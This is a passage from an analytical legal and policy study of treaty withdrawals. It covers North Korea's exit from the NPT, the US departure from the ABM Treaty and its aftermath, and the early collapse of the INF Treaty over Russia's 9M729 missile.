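On 11 May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. Bunn and Timerbaev report that the Council did no more because China would not agree to compel North Korea to stay in the treaty. The United States opened direct talks instead. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the two governments issued a joint statement. The United States promised not to use or threaten force, including nuclear weapons, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

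North Korea claimed that this gave it a "unique status", neither fully in the treaty nor out of it. It let the IAEA replace tapes and batteries in the monitoring equipment, but not carry out full inspections. The dispute intensified again in June 1994, when North Korea left the IAEA (though not the NPT) and President Clinton considered using force. Former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that the North Koreans would negotiate. Bunn and Timerbaev misdate this call to 1993.

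The result was the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its existing reactors and its plutonium plant. In return, the United States agreed to arrange the supply of light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs, by a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was finished, the United States would also supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, so the agency still could not find out how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992.

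By 2002 each side had good reason to complain. The reactor contract was almost eight months late, and according to KCNA only the basic site work was complete by January 2003. The United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, and North Korea apparently admitted it. In November the United States decided to stop the oil shipments, and North Korea then announced that it would restart its reactors. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

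On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal". In its statement, it accused the United States of breaking its promises of 1993 (KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003)). President George W. Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" and, North Korea claimed, had made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. It also complained about an IAEA resolution adopted four days earlier, which it said the United States had instigated. North Korea denied that it intended to make nuclear weapons and offered to prove this through separate checks agreed with the United States. Its UN ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, told reporters that the withdrawal would take effect the next day (the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003)).

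### Could the old notice resume?

North Korea's claim has some basis. Article X neither allows nor forbids pausing a notice of withdrawal, and the American negotiators had agreed to a text in which North Korea suspended its withdrawal instead of cancelling it. KCNA also quotes an American official and Blix acknowledging North Korea's unique position.

But the joint statement was a deal between two governments, and North Korea owed notice to every party to the treaty and to the Security Council. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but does not provide for suspending one. If suspension were allowed, any state could give notice, suspend it on the last day and from then on be able to leave with one day's warning. The other parties would have almost no time to respond.

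Bunn and Timerbaev point out a further problem with North Korea's reasons for leaving. If it was completing its 1993 notice, it had to rely on the reasons it gave then, and a military exercise held ten years earlier could hardly justify leaving in 2003. If it was relying on the Bush administration's actions, it was giving a new notice, and the three-month notice period started again.

Lawyers disagree about what follows from a notice that is too short. Helfer generally holds that an attempt to leave a treaty without meeting its conditions has no effect. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, was less sure. He read the three months' notice as a promise rather than a condition of a valid exit, so North Korea might have left at once but owed reparation to any state that could show harm from the short notice. He also considered that the withdrawal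 might have taken effect after three months, whatever North Korea intended. This seems the most sensible answer, because by 10 April 2003 the other parties had received the full three months' notice and a statement of current reasons. North Korea's one-day claim then fails, though it would have gained the country only three months.

### Did the events qualify?

Bunn and Timerbaev reject all of North Korea's reasons. They argue that Team Spirit was not extraordinary, since the two allies had held such exercises many times, and that it did not involve nuclear weapons, which the United States had already removed from South Korea. They also argue that the inspectors' alleged bias was unrelated to the subject of the treaty.

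They are right about the exercise, but their argument about the inspectors is weak. The IAEA was in North Korea to verify the NPT, so serious misconduct by its staff would surely relate to the treaty's subject. But North Korea's evidence of bias was mostly the demand for a special inspection, which its own safeguards agreement allowed. The agency had doubts because of its own samples, not only because of what another government told it.

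North Korea gave better reasons in 2003. It claimed that the United States planned to strike it, based on American press reports of March 2002 that listed it among seven countries the United States might attack with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power's plan to strike a state that has given up nuclear weapons would clearly relate to the treaty's subject and could jeopardize that state's supreme interests. Kirgis thought it did not matter legally whether the accusation was true, because Article X leaves the decision to the departing state and the NPT has no procedure for testing that state's good faith.

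### Leaving while in breach

Ahlström contrasts North Korea's withdrawal with the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The United States left before it built anything the treaty prohibited, whereas North Korea invoked the exit clause after it had violated the NPT. North Korea denied the violation. In a memorandum circulated by the United Nations (1995), it argued that the safeguards agreement obliged it to accept inspections but not to open military sites. The IAEA answered that a site's military character does not exempt it from inspection if there is reason to think the site matters for safeguards.

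Even if North Korea was in breach, Article X does not reserve the right to leave for states that have complied. The judges in the Danube case held Hungary's own wrongdoing against it, but Hungary had no exit clause to rely on. The same bar is hard to read into a clause that lets each state judge its own supreme interests. A state in breach therefore probably keeps the right to leave, but it remains responsible for what it did as a party. That responsibility meant little in North Korea's case because the inspectors who could have established the facts had gone.

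### The Security Council leaves the question open

UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003) reports that the Council's president circulated North Korea's letter on the day of the announcement and promised consultations the following week. On 12 February the IAEA again reported North Korea to the Council for non-compliance. If the withdrawal took effect only after three months, North Korea was still a party to the treaty on that date. Kirgis had pointed out that the Council did not need to settle this, because it could find a threat to the peace and impose sanctions even if the withdrawal was lawful. But China and Russia wanted negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed an order to North Korea. Pak had warned that his government would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The Council took no action against the withdrawal.

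The other parties avoided the question too. When they met in Geneva that spring to prepare for the next review conference, the chairman, László Molnár of Hungary, kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to debate whether to put it on the table. In 2005 the G8 governments called on North Korea to return to full compliance with the NPT, which implied that it was still bound. The ambiguity was convenient because accepting the withdrawal would have meant conceding that a state under investigation could leave on a day's notice, and rejecting it would have left the parties with a member they could not make comply.

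### Resolution 1718

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in goods for its nuclear and missile programmes. The resolution also banned the supply of luxury goods and required states to freeze the assets of people and organizations involved in those programmes.

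The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to the peace and binds North Korea as a UN member, whether or not it belongs to the NPT. It demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty, and ordered it to act in accordance with the obligations of NPT parties. The Council thus imposed the substance of the treaty on North Korea without deciding whether North Korea had left. It imposed sanctions only after the test, more than three and a half years after the withdrawal, so they do not really contradict Ahlström, who had found no negative consequences for withdrawing.

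They did not bring North Korea back. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a freeze at its main nuclear site but had to leave in 2009, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, and outside observers believe it has dozens of warheads. In May 2026 its UN envoy said the NPT would not bind it "under any circumstances whatsoever" (The Straits Times' *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). That September, a vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that its status as a nuclear-armed state was permanent (The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026)).

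### Attempts to make exit costlier

North Korea's exit, and the fear that Iran might follow, led several governments to propose changes before the treaty's review conference in 2005. Bunn and Timerbaev collected the main ones:

- Japan wanted the parties to affirm that a state remains responsible after it leaves for violations it committed as a party. The United States made a similar proposal.
- The European Union proposed that a departing state should stop using nuclear equipment and material it had acquired from other countries. The items would be frozen under IAEA control, then dismantled or returned to the supplier. Japan wanted suppliers to write a right of return into their contracts.
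- The United States wanted the Security Council to meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General had already recommended that a notice should trigger an immediate check of whether the state had complied with the treaty.

The rule on returning equipment would have done little about North Korea's plutonium. The Soviet Union had supplied a research reactor in the 1960s, but North Korea later learned to refine its own uranium and build its own reactors and separation plant. Such a rule works better against a country that depends on imported reactors and fuel. An immediate check would have been more useful, because the dispute was about what North Korea had already done. Inspectors would still have needed North Korea's permission to enter, though.

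None of these proposals became part of the treaty. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA Board. It binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that wanted to keep an easy exit could refuse to ratify. Russia supported stronger political measures but opposed any revision of the treaty, and the United States, despite its own proposals, insisted that withdrawal was a sovereign right. Most governments therefore sought an agreed statement on how to apply Article X. But review conferences work by consensus, and the 2005 conference ended without any substantive conclusions.

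The proposals got furthest in the Security Council. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back their equipment. But the Council promised only to take up a withdrawal, and any permanent member can still veto further action.

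The parties were due to discuss withdrawal again at the review conference of April and May 2026, which was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that negotiators had already dropped a paragraph about North Korea's nuclear programme from the final draft, apparently because Russia objected.

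## The United States leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001–2002

The United States completed its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty seven months before North Korea declared itself out of the NPT. It followed the treaty's procedure exactly, giving Russia the full six months' notice and stating its reasons, and it built nothing the treaty prohibited until the notice period ended. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not call it unlawful. People still argue about whether the American reasons met the treaty's test for withdrawal, whether the President could act without Congress, and how much harm the exit did.

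### Why limit a defence?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 26 May 1972. Penney (2002), in *Is that Legal?*, links the treaty to the theory of mutual assured destruction, which holds that neither side will start a nuclear war if each knows that the other could still destroy it in retaliation. Missile defences make that retaliation less certain.

A missile shield that is nearly useless to a country under attack can be valuable to one planning an attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack could destroy 90 per cent of them on the ground. One side also has 100 interceptors, each of which stops one incoming warhead four times out of five. Against an attack by all 1,000 warheads, the interceptors would stop about 80 and let 920 through. But if the side with the interceptors struck first, only 100 enemy warheads would survive to retaliate, and about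 20 of those would get through. In a crisis, the side without a shield would know this and might fire early to avoid losing its missiles.

It could also build more missiles. To get 100 warheads past the interceptors, it would need 180 to survive, and so an arsenal of 1,800. On these assumptions, 100 interceptors would lead it to add 800 warheads. The negotiators wanted to prevent that kind of race, and on the same day the two governments also froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years.

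The treaty therefore prohibited any defence of a country's whole territory. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of its long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Defending a missile field is less dangerous than defending cities, because it protects the ability to retaliate. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site with up to 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, while the United States built one in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976. Under Article V, neither side could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

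Many Americans thought it perverse to leave their cities undefended on purpose. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with weapons such as space-based lasers. His administration stayed in the treaty but in October 1985 adopted a "broad" interpretation, under which the treaty allowed testing of defences that used technologies unknown in 1972. Congress, the Soviet Union and America's allies objected, and the Clinton administration returned to the original interpretation in 1993.

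### The attempt to amend the treaty

By then one of the treaty's two parties, the Soviet Union, no longer existed. In September 1997 the United States agreed with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine that those four would jointly take its place and share a single missile-defence site. The five governments also agreed how to distinguish defences against long-range missiles, which the treaty limited, from defences against shorter-range missiles, which it did not. President Clinton promised to send the succession agreement to the Senate but never did, so it did not enter into force.

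Clinton also tried to change the main limit. In 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a defence of the whole country as soon as the technology allowed. Clinton's administration asked Russia for an amendment that would allow about 100 interceptors in Alaska, enough to stop a handful of missiles from a country like North Korea. Russia refused because it feared that the radars and silos would become the base for a much larger defence. In September 2000, after two of three intercept tests had failed, Clinton left the decision on whether to deploy to his successor.

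George W. Bush had little interest in amending the treaty. In May 2001 he said the country had to move beyond the treaty's constraints, and in July he and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, agreed to hold talks covering both offensive and defensive weapons. The treaty was already delaying tests. In October the Pentagon postponed several in which ship-borne and other radars would have tracked missiles, because those tests might have violated the treaty.

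Bush and Putin met again in mid-November, in Washington and at Bush's Texas ranch. Russia was reportedly willing to relax the rules on testing if the treaty survived. But an amendment would only have changed the limits, and the administration had not settled on a design for its defences, so it expected to exceed any new limits before long. Bush publicly acknowledged "different points of view", and Putin said Russia's position had not changed. The White House also considered suspending the articles that restricted testing, with or without Russia's agreement. It chose to withdraw instead, and gave notice a month after the meeting.

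### Were these extraordinary events?

In its notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said that it had made the treaty with a country that ceased to exist in 1991, and that its relations with Russia were now cooperative. It then listed the events that had jeopardized its interests: a number of states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, some of them had recently shown that they were prepared to use such weapons against the United States, and several states were developing long-range missiles. The notice does not name the attacks of 11 September, but Bush did in his speech on the day of the notice.

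The end of the Soviet Union was certainly an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject, as the supreme-interests clause required. But it had hardly jeopardized the supreme interests of the United States, because it had made the country safer, as the notice itself implies. It had also happened ten years earlier, and Washington had since negotiated over the treaty as though it were still in force. Some American lawyers argued that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved, which would have left the United States with nothing to withdraw from. The administration avoided the question by sending its notice to all four successor states.

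The missile programmes fit the withdrawal clause much better, since the treaty was about missile defence. North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998. It is less clear whether a slow and widely predicted spread of technology counts as an extraordinary event, or whether it had already jeopardized anything. Of the countries Washington worried about in 2001, only Russia and China had missiles that could reach the American mainland. Senator Jack Reed objected that the defences the treaty prohibited were "mere concepts that are years away", according to the Arms Control Association. He was right about space-based weapons, but not about the interceptors in Alaska, where construction began two days after the treaty ended. A government that must give six months' notice and then spend years building defences can reasonably act before the threat is complete.

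The attacks of 11 September were extraordinary and touched supreme interests. But the attackers used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped, as Reed and several Russian officials pointed out. Bush answered that terrorists and the states supporting them also sought missiles. The timing weakens this argument, because he had been committed to the shield since early in his presidency. According to Penney, officials were saying within a week of the attacks that withdrawal had, if anything, become more likely. The attacks probably made it easier to leave the treaty, but they did not cause the decision.

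Ackerman (2002), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, gave a plainer reason for the exit, which was that the treaty limited the testing of missile defences. Those limits were the purpose of the treaty, not an event. Penney doubted that the administration's case made the withdrawal lawful, although it was a respectable policy argument. The doubt seems fair for two of the three grounds. But the third, the missile programmes, comes close enough to qualifying that a government could honestly have decided it did, and even the stricter, good-faith reading of the clause requires no more than that.

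In any case, Russia, the only state likely to contest the point, did not do so. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, accepted that the treaty gave each party the right to leave in extraordinary circumstances. He added that the withdrawal had not surprised him and did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences.

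### Who can take the United States out of a treaty?

The challenge to the withdrawal came from inside the United States. The Constitution lets the President make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but it has no provision for ending them.

By 15 November 2001, the administration had legal advice from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the rest of the executive branch on law. The White House had asked only about suspending the articles that restricted testing. The resulting advice, *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (Yoo and Delahunty, 2001), based the power to suspend a treaty on a larger power to terminate one, so most of its argument also supports withdrawal.

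They started from the Constitution's wording, which gives Congress only the legislative powers that it lists but gives the President "the executive Power" without a list. They classed treaty-making as an executive power and the Senate's consent as a narrow exception to it. On this view, the President holds any power over treaties that the text does not assign to someone else, including the power to end them. They also relied on past practice. In an earlier lawsuit, the government had counted 26 occasions on which Presidents acted to terminate treaties, 13 of them without Congress. They cited cases in which Presidents had suspended treaties, as President Roosevelt did with the London Naval Treaty of 1936 when war broke out in Europe.

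The historical part of the argument is the weakest. If Presidents acted alone 13 times out of 26, Congress took part in the other half. Taheran (2023) reports in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* that early Presidents generally obtained or sought Congress's approval, and that acting alone became normal only gradually. Yoo and Delahunty themselves name Abraham Lincoln as apparently the first President to end a treaty without prior authority, and Congress approved his action afterwards. They admitted that they had not reviewed the record independently, and argued instead that their critics would have to show an unbroken practice of Presidents giving way to Congress, which almost no one could do.

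They went further on suspension, arguing that the President could suspend a treaty whenever he thought it in the national interest, whether or not doing so complied with international law. The Knight Institute's *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* notes that the Justice Department partly rescinded the opinion in 2009.

In December 1978 President Carter recognized the People's Republic of China and announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him in the earlier case, *Goldwater v. Carter*. A trial judge agreed that Congress had to take part in ending the treaty, but the appeals court reversed him. Its best argument was that if leaving a treaty needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, just over a third of the senators could keep the country in a treaty that the President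 and all the other senators wanted to leave.

In 1979 the Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's judgment and ordered the dismissal of the case. Only four of the nine justices thought that the issue was a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches, so the votes do not support Yoo and Delahunty's broad conclusion that no court could review a President's decision to leave a treaty. Justice Lewis Powell voted to dismiss because the dispute was not ripe, since Congress had not yet confronted the President. He thought the courts might have to decide the issue if Congress ever did. Yoo and Delahunty are careless about whether Congress had done so. They write in their main text that the Senate "adopted" a resolution against Carter, but their footnote explains that it never took a final vote.

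Congress did no more in 2002. Senator Russ Feingold tried and failed in early June to open a Senate debate on the withdrawal, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*. On 11 June, two days before the treaty ended, Representative Dennis Kucinich and 30 other members of the House sued the President, and another member joined them later. They argued that because the Constitution makes both treaties and statutes the "supreme law of the land", a President cannot cancel a treaty alone, just as he cannot repeal a statute alone. Yoo and Delahunty had already rejected this comparison because a President can decline to ratify a treaty even after the Senate has approved it.

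Judge John Bates did not rule on that argument. He dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* on 30 December 2002. According to the Arms Control Association (2003), he ruled that the members had no standing to sue because they had suffered no personal injury, and that the issue was a political question as long as Congress had not asserted itself. The members did not appeal.

Both cases therefore leave open what happens if Congress does assert itself. Taheran argues that Congress can restrict the President's power to leave treaties, and that the Supreme Court should enforce the restriction. She relies on a 1952 opinion in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. The opposing view is that only the President can deal with foreign governments, so Congress cannot order him to keep a treaty or end one.

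Congress has since tried to limit the President's power to leave treaties. In 2019 it prohibited the use of government money to leave NATO. President Trump signed the law but objected that it intruded on his exclusive authority. The same law required him to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In May 2020 his administration gave notice without waiting, and the Justice Department later declared the requirement unconstitutional. In December 2023 Congress went further and barred any President from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress.

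Even a court willing to enforce such a law might act too late, since other governments could treat a properly signed notice as valid even if it broke American law. A judge would have to rule before the notice took effect, while the United States could still revoke it, which would require a prompt lawsuit and a quick ruling. Kucinich and his colleagues did not sue until two days before the six-month notice period expired, and Bates ruled six months after the treaty had ended.

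### START II and the Moscow Treaty

START II was the first treaty to fail as a result. Signed in 1993, it would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles carrying several warheads each, which are tempting targets because one incoming warhead can destroy many. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996, but the Russian parliament did so only in April 2000, with conditions. Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) reprints a clause of the Russian law that lists American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the "extraordinary events" that would entitle Russia to leave START II. Russia had thus announced its response in advance, using the language of the withdrawal clause.

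On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The loss was limited because START II had never entered into force. Russia had made its entry into force conditional on the 1997 agreements, which Clinton had not sent to the Senate. But the declaration freed Russia from the duty not to undermine a treaty it had signed, and Russia then kept its old multiple-warhead missiles and built new ones.

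Three weeks before the exit took effect, Bush and Putin signed a replacement of sorts. Bush had already announced that the United States would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and was prepared to do this without a treaty, but Putin wanted the cuts in a binding text. Kartchner and Pitman (2002), in *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World*, had suggested that Russia might need formal agreements as a sign of its parity with the United States, and might be reluctant to lose the inspections that came with them.

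The result was the Moscow Treaty of 24 May 2002. It required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 warheads by 31 December 2012, and it was an unusually loose treaty:

- It had no inspections of its own, and depended on those of the 1991 START treaty, which were due to end in December 2009.
- It set no intermediate targets, so a party could have any number of warheads it liked until the last day.
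- It was due to expire on the same day that the limit took effect, unless the parties extended it.
- Either party could leave on three months' notice without citing any extraordinary event.

The United States deliberately left out a supreme-interests clause, having just had to fit its reasons for leaving the ABM Treaty into one. The State Department told the Senate that the more general withdrawal wording gave each party greater flexibility to respond to unforeseen circumstances.

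### Forty-four interceptors

In December 2002 Bush ordered the military to begin deploying a national missile defence. The first interceptor went into its silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, in July 2004. There were 30 interceptors by the end of 2010 and 44 by the end of 2017, 40 of them in Alaska and four in California. They have hit their targets in a little more than half of their tests.

That is fewer than half of the 100 interceptors that the treaty permitted. The United States still could not have built the system without leaving, since the treaty prohibited any defence of the whole country and did not allow a site in Alaska. But the system would have fitted within the amendment that Clinton proposed and Russia refused. Russia might have done better to accept, because it would have kept limits on later American defences. The United States later put interceptors on ships, although Article V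 had prohibited even testing sea-based defences, and in 2020 one of these ships destroyed a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile.

In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons to the Russian parliament and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. They included:

- *Sarmat*, a heavy missile that can approach the United States over the South Pole, away from the Alaskan interceptors.
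- *Avangard*, a glider that a missile releases at very high speed and that can change course on its way down. Russia put it into service in December 2019.
- *Burevestnik*, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, meant to fly low and for very long distances.
- *Poseidon*, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would carry a large warhead across an ocean.

Russia announced long-range tests of the last two in October 2025.

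### How much harm did the exit do?

Defenders of the withdrawal can point out that the new arms race critics had predicted did not occur for more than a decade. According to figures the US government later declassified, its stockpile fell from about 10,500 warheads in 2001 to about 5,100 in 2009 and about 3,750 in 2020. Russia's stockpile also shrank, and in 2010 the two countries agreed on lower limits in New START. Putin had said that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia.

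The critics answer that the harm came later, in the form of the weapons Putin unveiled in 2018. The falling totals don't show that leaving was harmless, because both sides of the argument would expect them. Bush announced the American cuts a month before he gave notice of withdrawal. Russia was retiring Soviet missiles that had grown too old to keep and had little money to replace them, so its arsenal would have shrunk with or without the treaty.

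The kind of weapon Russia chose to pay for is better evidence. A government that only wanted more warheads could have loaded them onto its existing missiles at much lower cost. A torpedo that crosses an ocean, or a cruise missile that flies too low for radar to detect easily, makes most sense to someone worried about interceptors. The 44 interceptors in Alaska could stop at best a few dozen of Russia's roughly 1,500 deployed warheads, so Russian planners seem to have been preparing for a much larger missile defense, which no treaty now prevented.

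However, work on the glider that became *Avangard* began in the 1980s, as a Soviet response to Reagan's missile-defence plans. Moscow was therefore preparing for the treaty's collapse while it was still in force. Putin also had an obvious interest in blaming Washington for weapons that he may have wanted anyway. Records of when and why Russia funded each project would settle much of this, but they are not public. On the evidence available, the withdrawal probably did not start all of these programmes, but it gave Russia a strong reason to finish them.

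China is a harder and perhaps more important case. It was never a party to the treaty but benefited from it. In 2001 China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, so a few dozen interceptors mattered far more to it than to Russia. On 10 September 2001 Joe Biden, who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, warned that a missile defence would lead China to expand its arsenal, and that India and then Pakistan would follow. For most of two decades he looked wrong, but the Pentagon's estimate of China's nuclear stockpile then rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads by 2024. Chinese officials have long complained about American missile defence, though China's growing wealth and its wider rivalry with the United States could also explain much of the increase.

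The lack of a limit on missile defences matters more now than in 2002. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole country that would include interceptors in space. Unlike the system in Alaska, it is meant to stop attacks from major nuclear powers as well as small ones. Russia and China jointly condemned the plan as destabilizing in May 2025.

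## The end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 2018–2025

In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which it had signed with Moscow in 1987. It said that Russia had been cheating for years, whereas it had left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of breaking it. It also complained about China, which had never belonged to the INF Treaty and had built a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. Russia could have met the first complaint by destroying the missile in question, but it could do nothing about China's missiles.

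### What the treaty banned

In the second half of the 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a three-warhead missile that could hit most of NATO's European members but not the United States. Some allies doubted that the United States would fire at the Soviet Union to defend them if that put American cities at risk. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe while seeking to negotiate limits on such missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The first missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. It later returned, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987.

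The treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. It also banned their launchers. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal. The negotiators singled out ground-launched missiles because their launchers are mobile and fairly easy to hide, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). By the deadline of June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American.

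The treaty let each side inspect the other's listed sites at short notice. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side could make 20 inspections a year at first, then 15, then ten, until inspections ended in 2001. After that, each government relied on its own satellites and other intelligence, and could raise doubts in a joint body called the Special Verification Commission. The treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw with six months' notice under the usual clause on extraordinary events.

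### The Russian missile

In July 2014 the US State Department announced that Russia had violated the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, but it did not name the missile or publish any evidence. The fullest public account came more than four years later, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said that Russia had probably begun developing the missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s and had finished a full series of flight tests by 2015.

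According to Coats, Russia disguised the tests by using an exception in the treaty. The treaty let a party test a missile from a fixed launcher on land, at any range, if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Either kind of test could pass as lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range. Coats said that Russia had fielded several battalions of it by late 2018. He published no flight data, so outsiders had to rely on his account of the distances.

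Russia did not admit that the missile existed until late 2017, when the United States published its Russian name, 9M729. Russia then described it as an improved version of a permitted missile, and said that a test at maximum range in September 2017 had covered less than 480 km. Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty with armed drones, target missiles used in missile-defence tests, and the Mk 41 launchers at American missile-defence sites in Europe (The Diplomat, 2018).

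The United States rejected all three charges. The charge about launchers was the most serious, because American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the Mk 41 launcher, and a Tomahawk fired from land would have violated the treaty. American officials said that the land-based launchers in Romania could not fire Tomahawks. The Army's later Typhon system, which does fire them from land, uses a variant of the same launcher. This makes Russia's concern seem more credible than it did in 2018, though it does not prove that the launchers in Romania broke the treaty.

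The evidence about the 9M729 has become stronger since the treaty ended, and the American accusation was very probably correct. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine 23 times since August, and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine has an interest in saying so, but Reuters also examined photographs of debris marked "9M729" from a village more than 600 km from Russian territory. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar who reviewed the images, found the parts consistent with what he expected the missile to look like. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile analyst quoted in The War Zone's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025), had already estimated a range of at least 1,700 km from the missile's technical features.

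Russia's reason for cheating is less obvious, since it could have left on six months' notice. According to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, approached his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, about a possible Russian withdrawal. A 2019 opinion article in The Moscow Times setting out the American position dates the first soundings about a joint exit to 2004. In 2007 Putin complained publicly that the treaty bound only Russia and the United States while other countries built the same missiles. But leaving openly would have freed the United States as well. Coats believed that Russia wanted to build its own force quietly while the United States remained bound.

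### The Chinese missiles

China was not a party to the treaty and did not limit its missiles. By one estimate from 2018, the treaty would have banned about 90 per cent of China's ground-launched missiles. From 2016 China deployed the DF-26, which has a range of about 4,000 km, enough to threaten American forces on Guam. The treaty allowed the United States to respond with missiles on ships and aircraft, but not with land-based missiles of similar range.

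On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from it. The announcement surprised many observers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, because less than a year earlier the administration had announced a strategy for bringing Russia back into compliance.

The two complaints differ in law. A breach gives the injured party remedies against the state that committed it, and that state can end the dispute by complying. China was not a party to the treaty, so it had not breached it, and its missiles could justify an exit only as an "extraordinary event". They fit that description about as well as the missile programmes that the United States cited in 2001. They clearly related to the treaty's subject, but China had built them openly over many years. The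 naval treaty of 1936 had an escalator clause that let the parties exceed a limit when a state outside the treaty did, but the INF Treaty had no equivalent.

The United States also weakened the pressure on Russia to comply when it cited China as a reason to leave the treaty. Before a government destroys a new missile, it will want to know that doing so would save the treaty. If the United States needed land-based missiles against China, it might have left even if Russia had complied.

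### Suspension and notice on the same day

The administration based its legal steps to leave the treaty on Russia's conduct. On 4 December 2018 the Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, declared Russia in material breach and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance. He said the United States would not test, produce or deploy any banned missile during those 60 days.

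American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Russians offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range. In return, the Americans would show that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés at an exhibition centre near Moscow. No American or other NATO officials attended.

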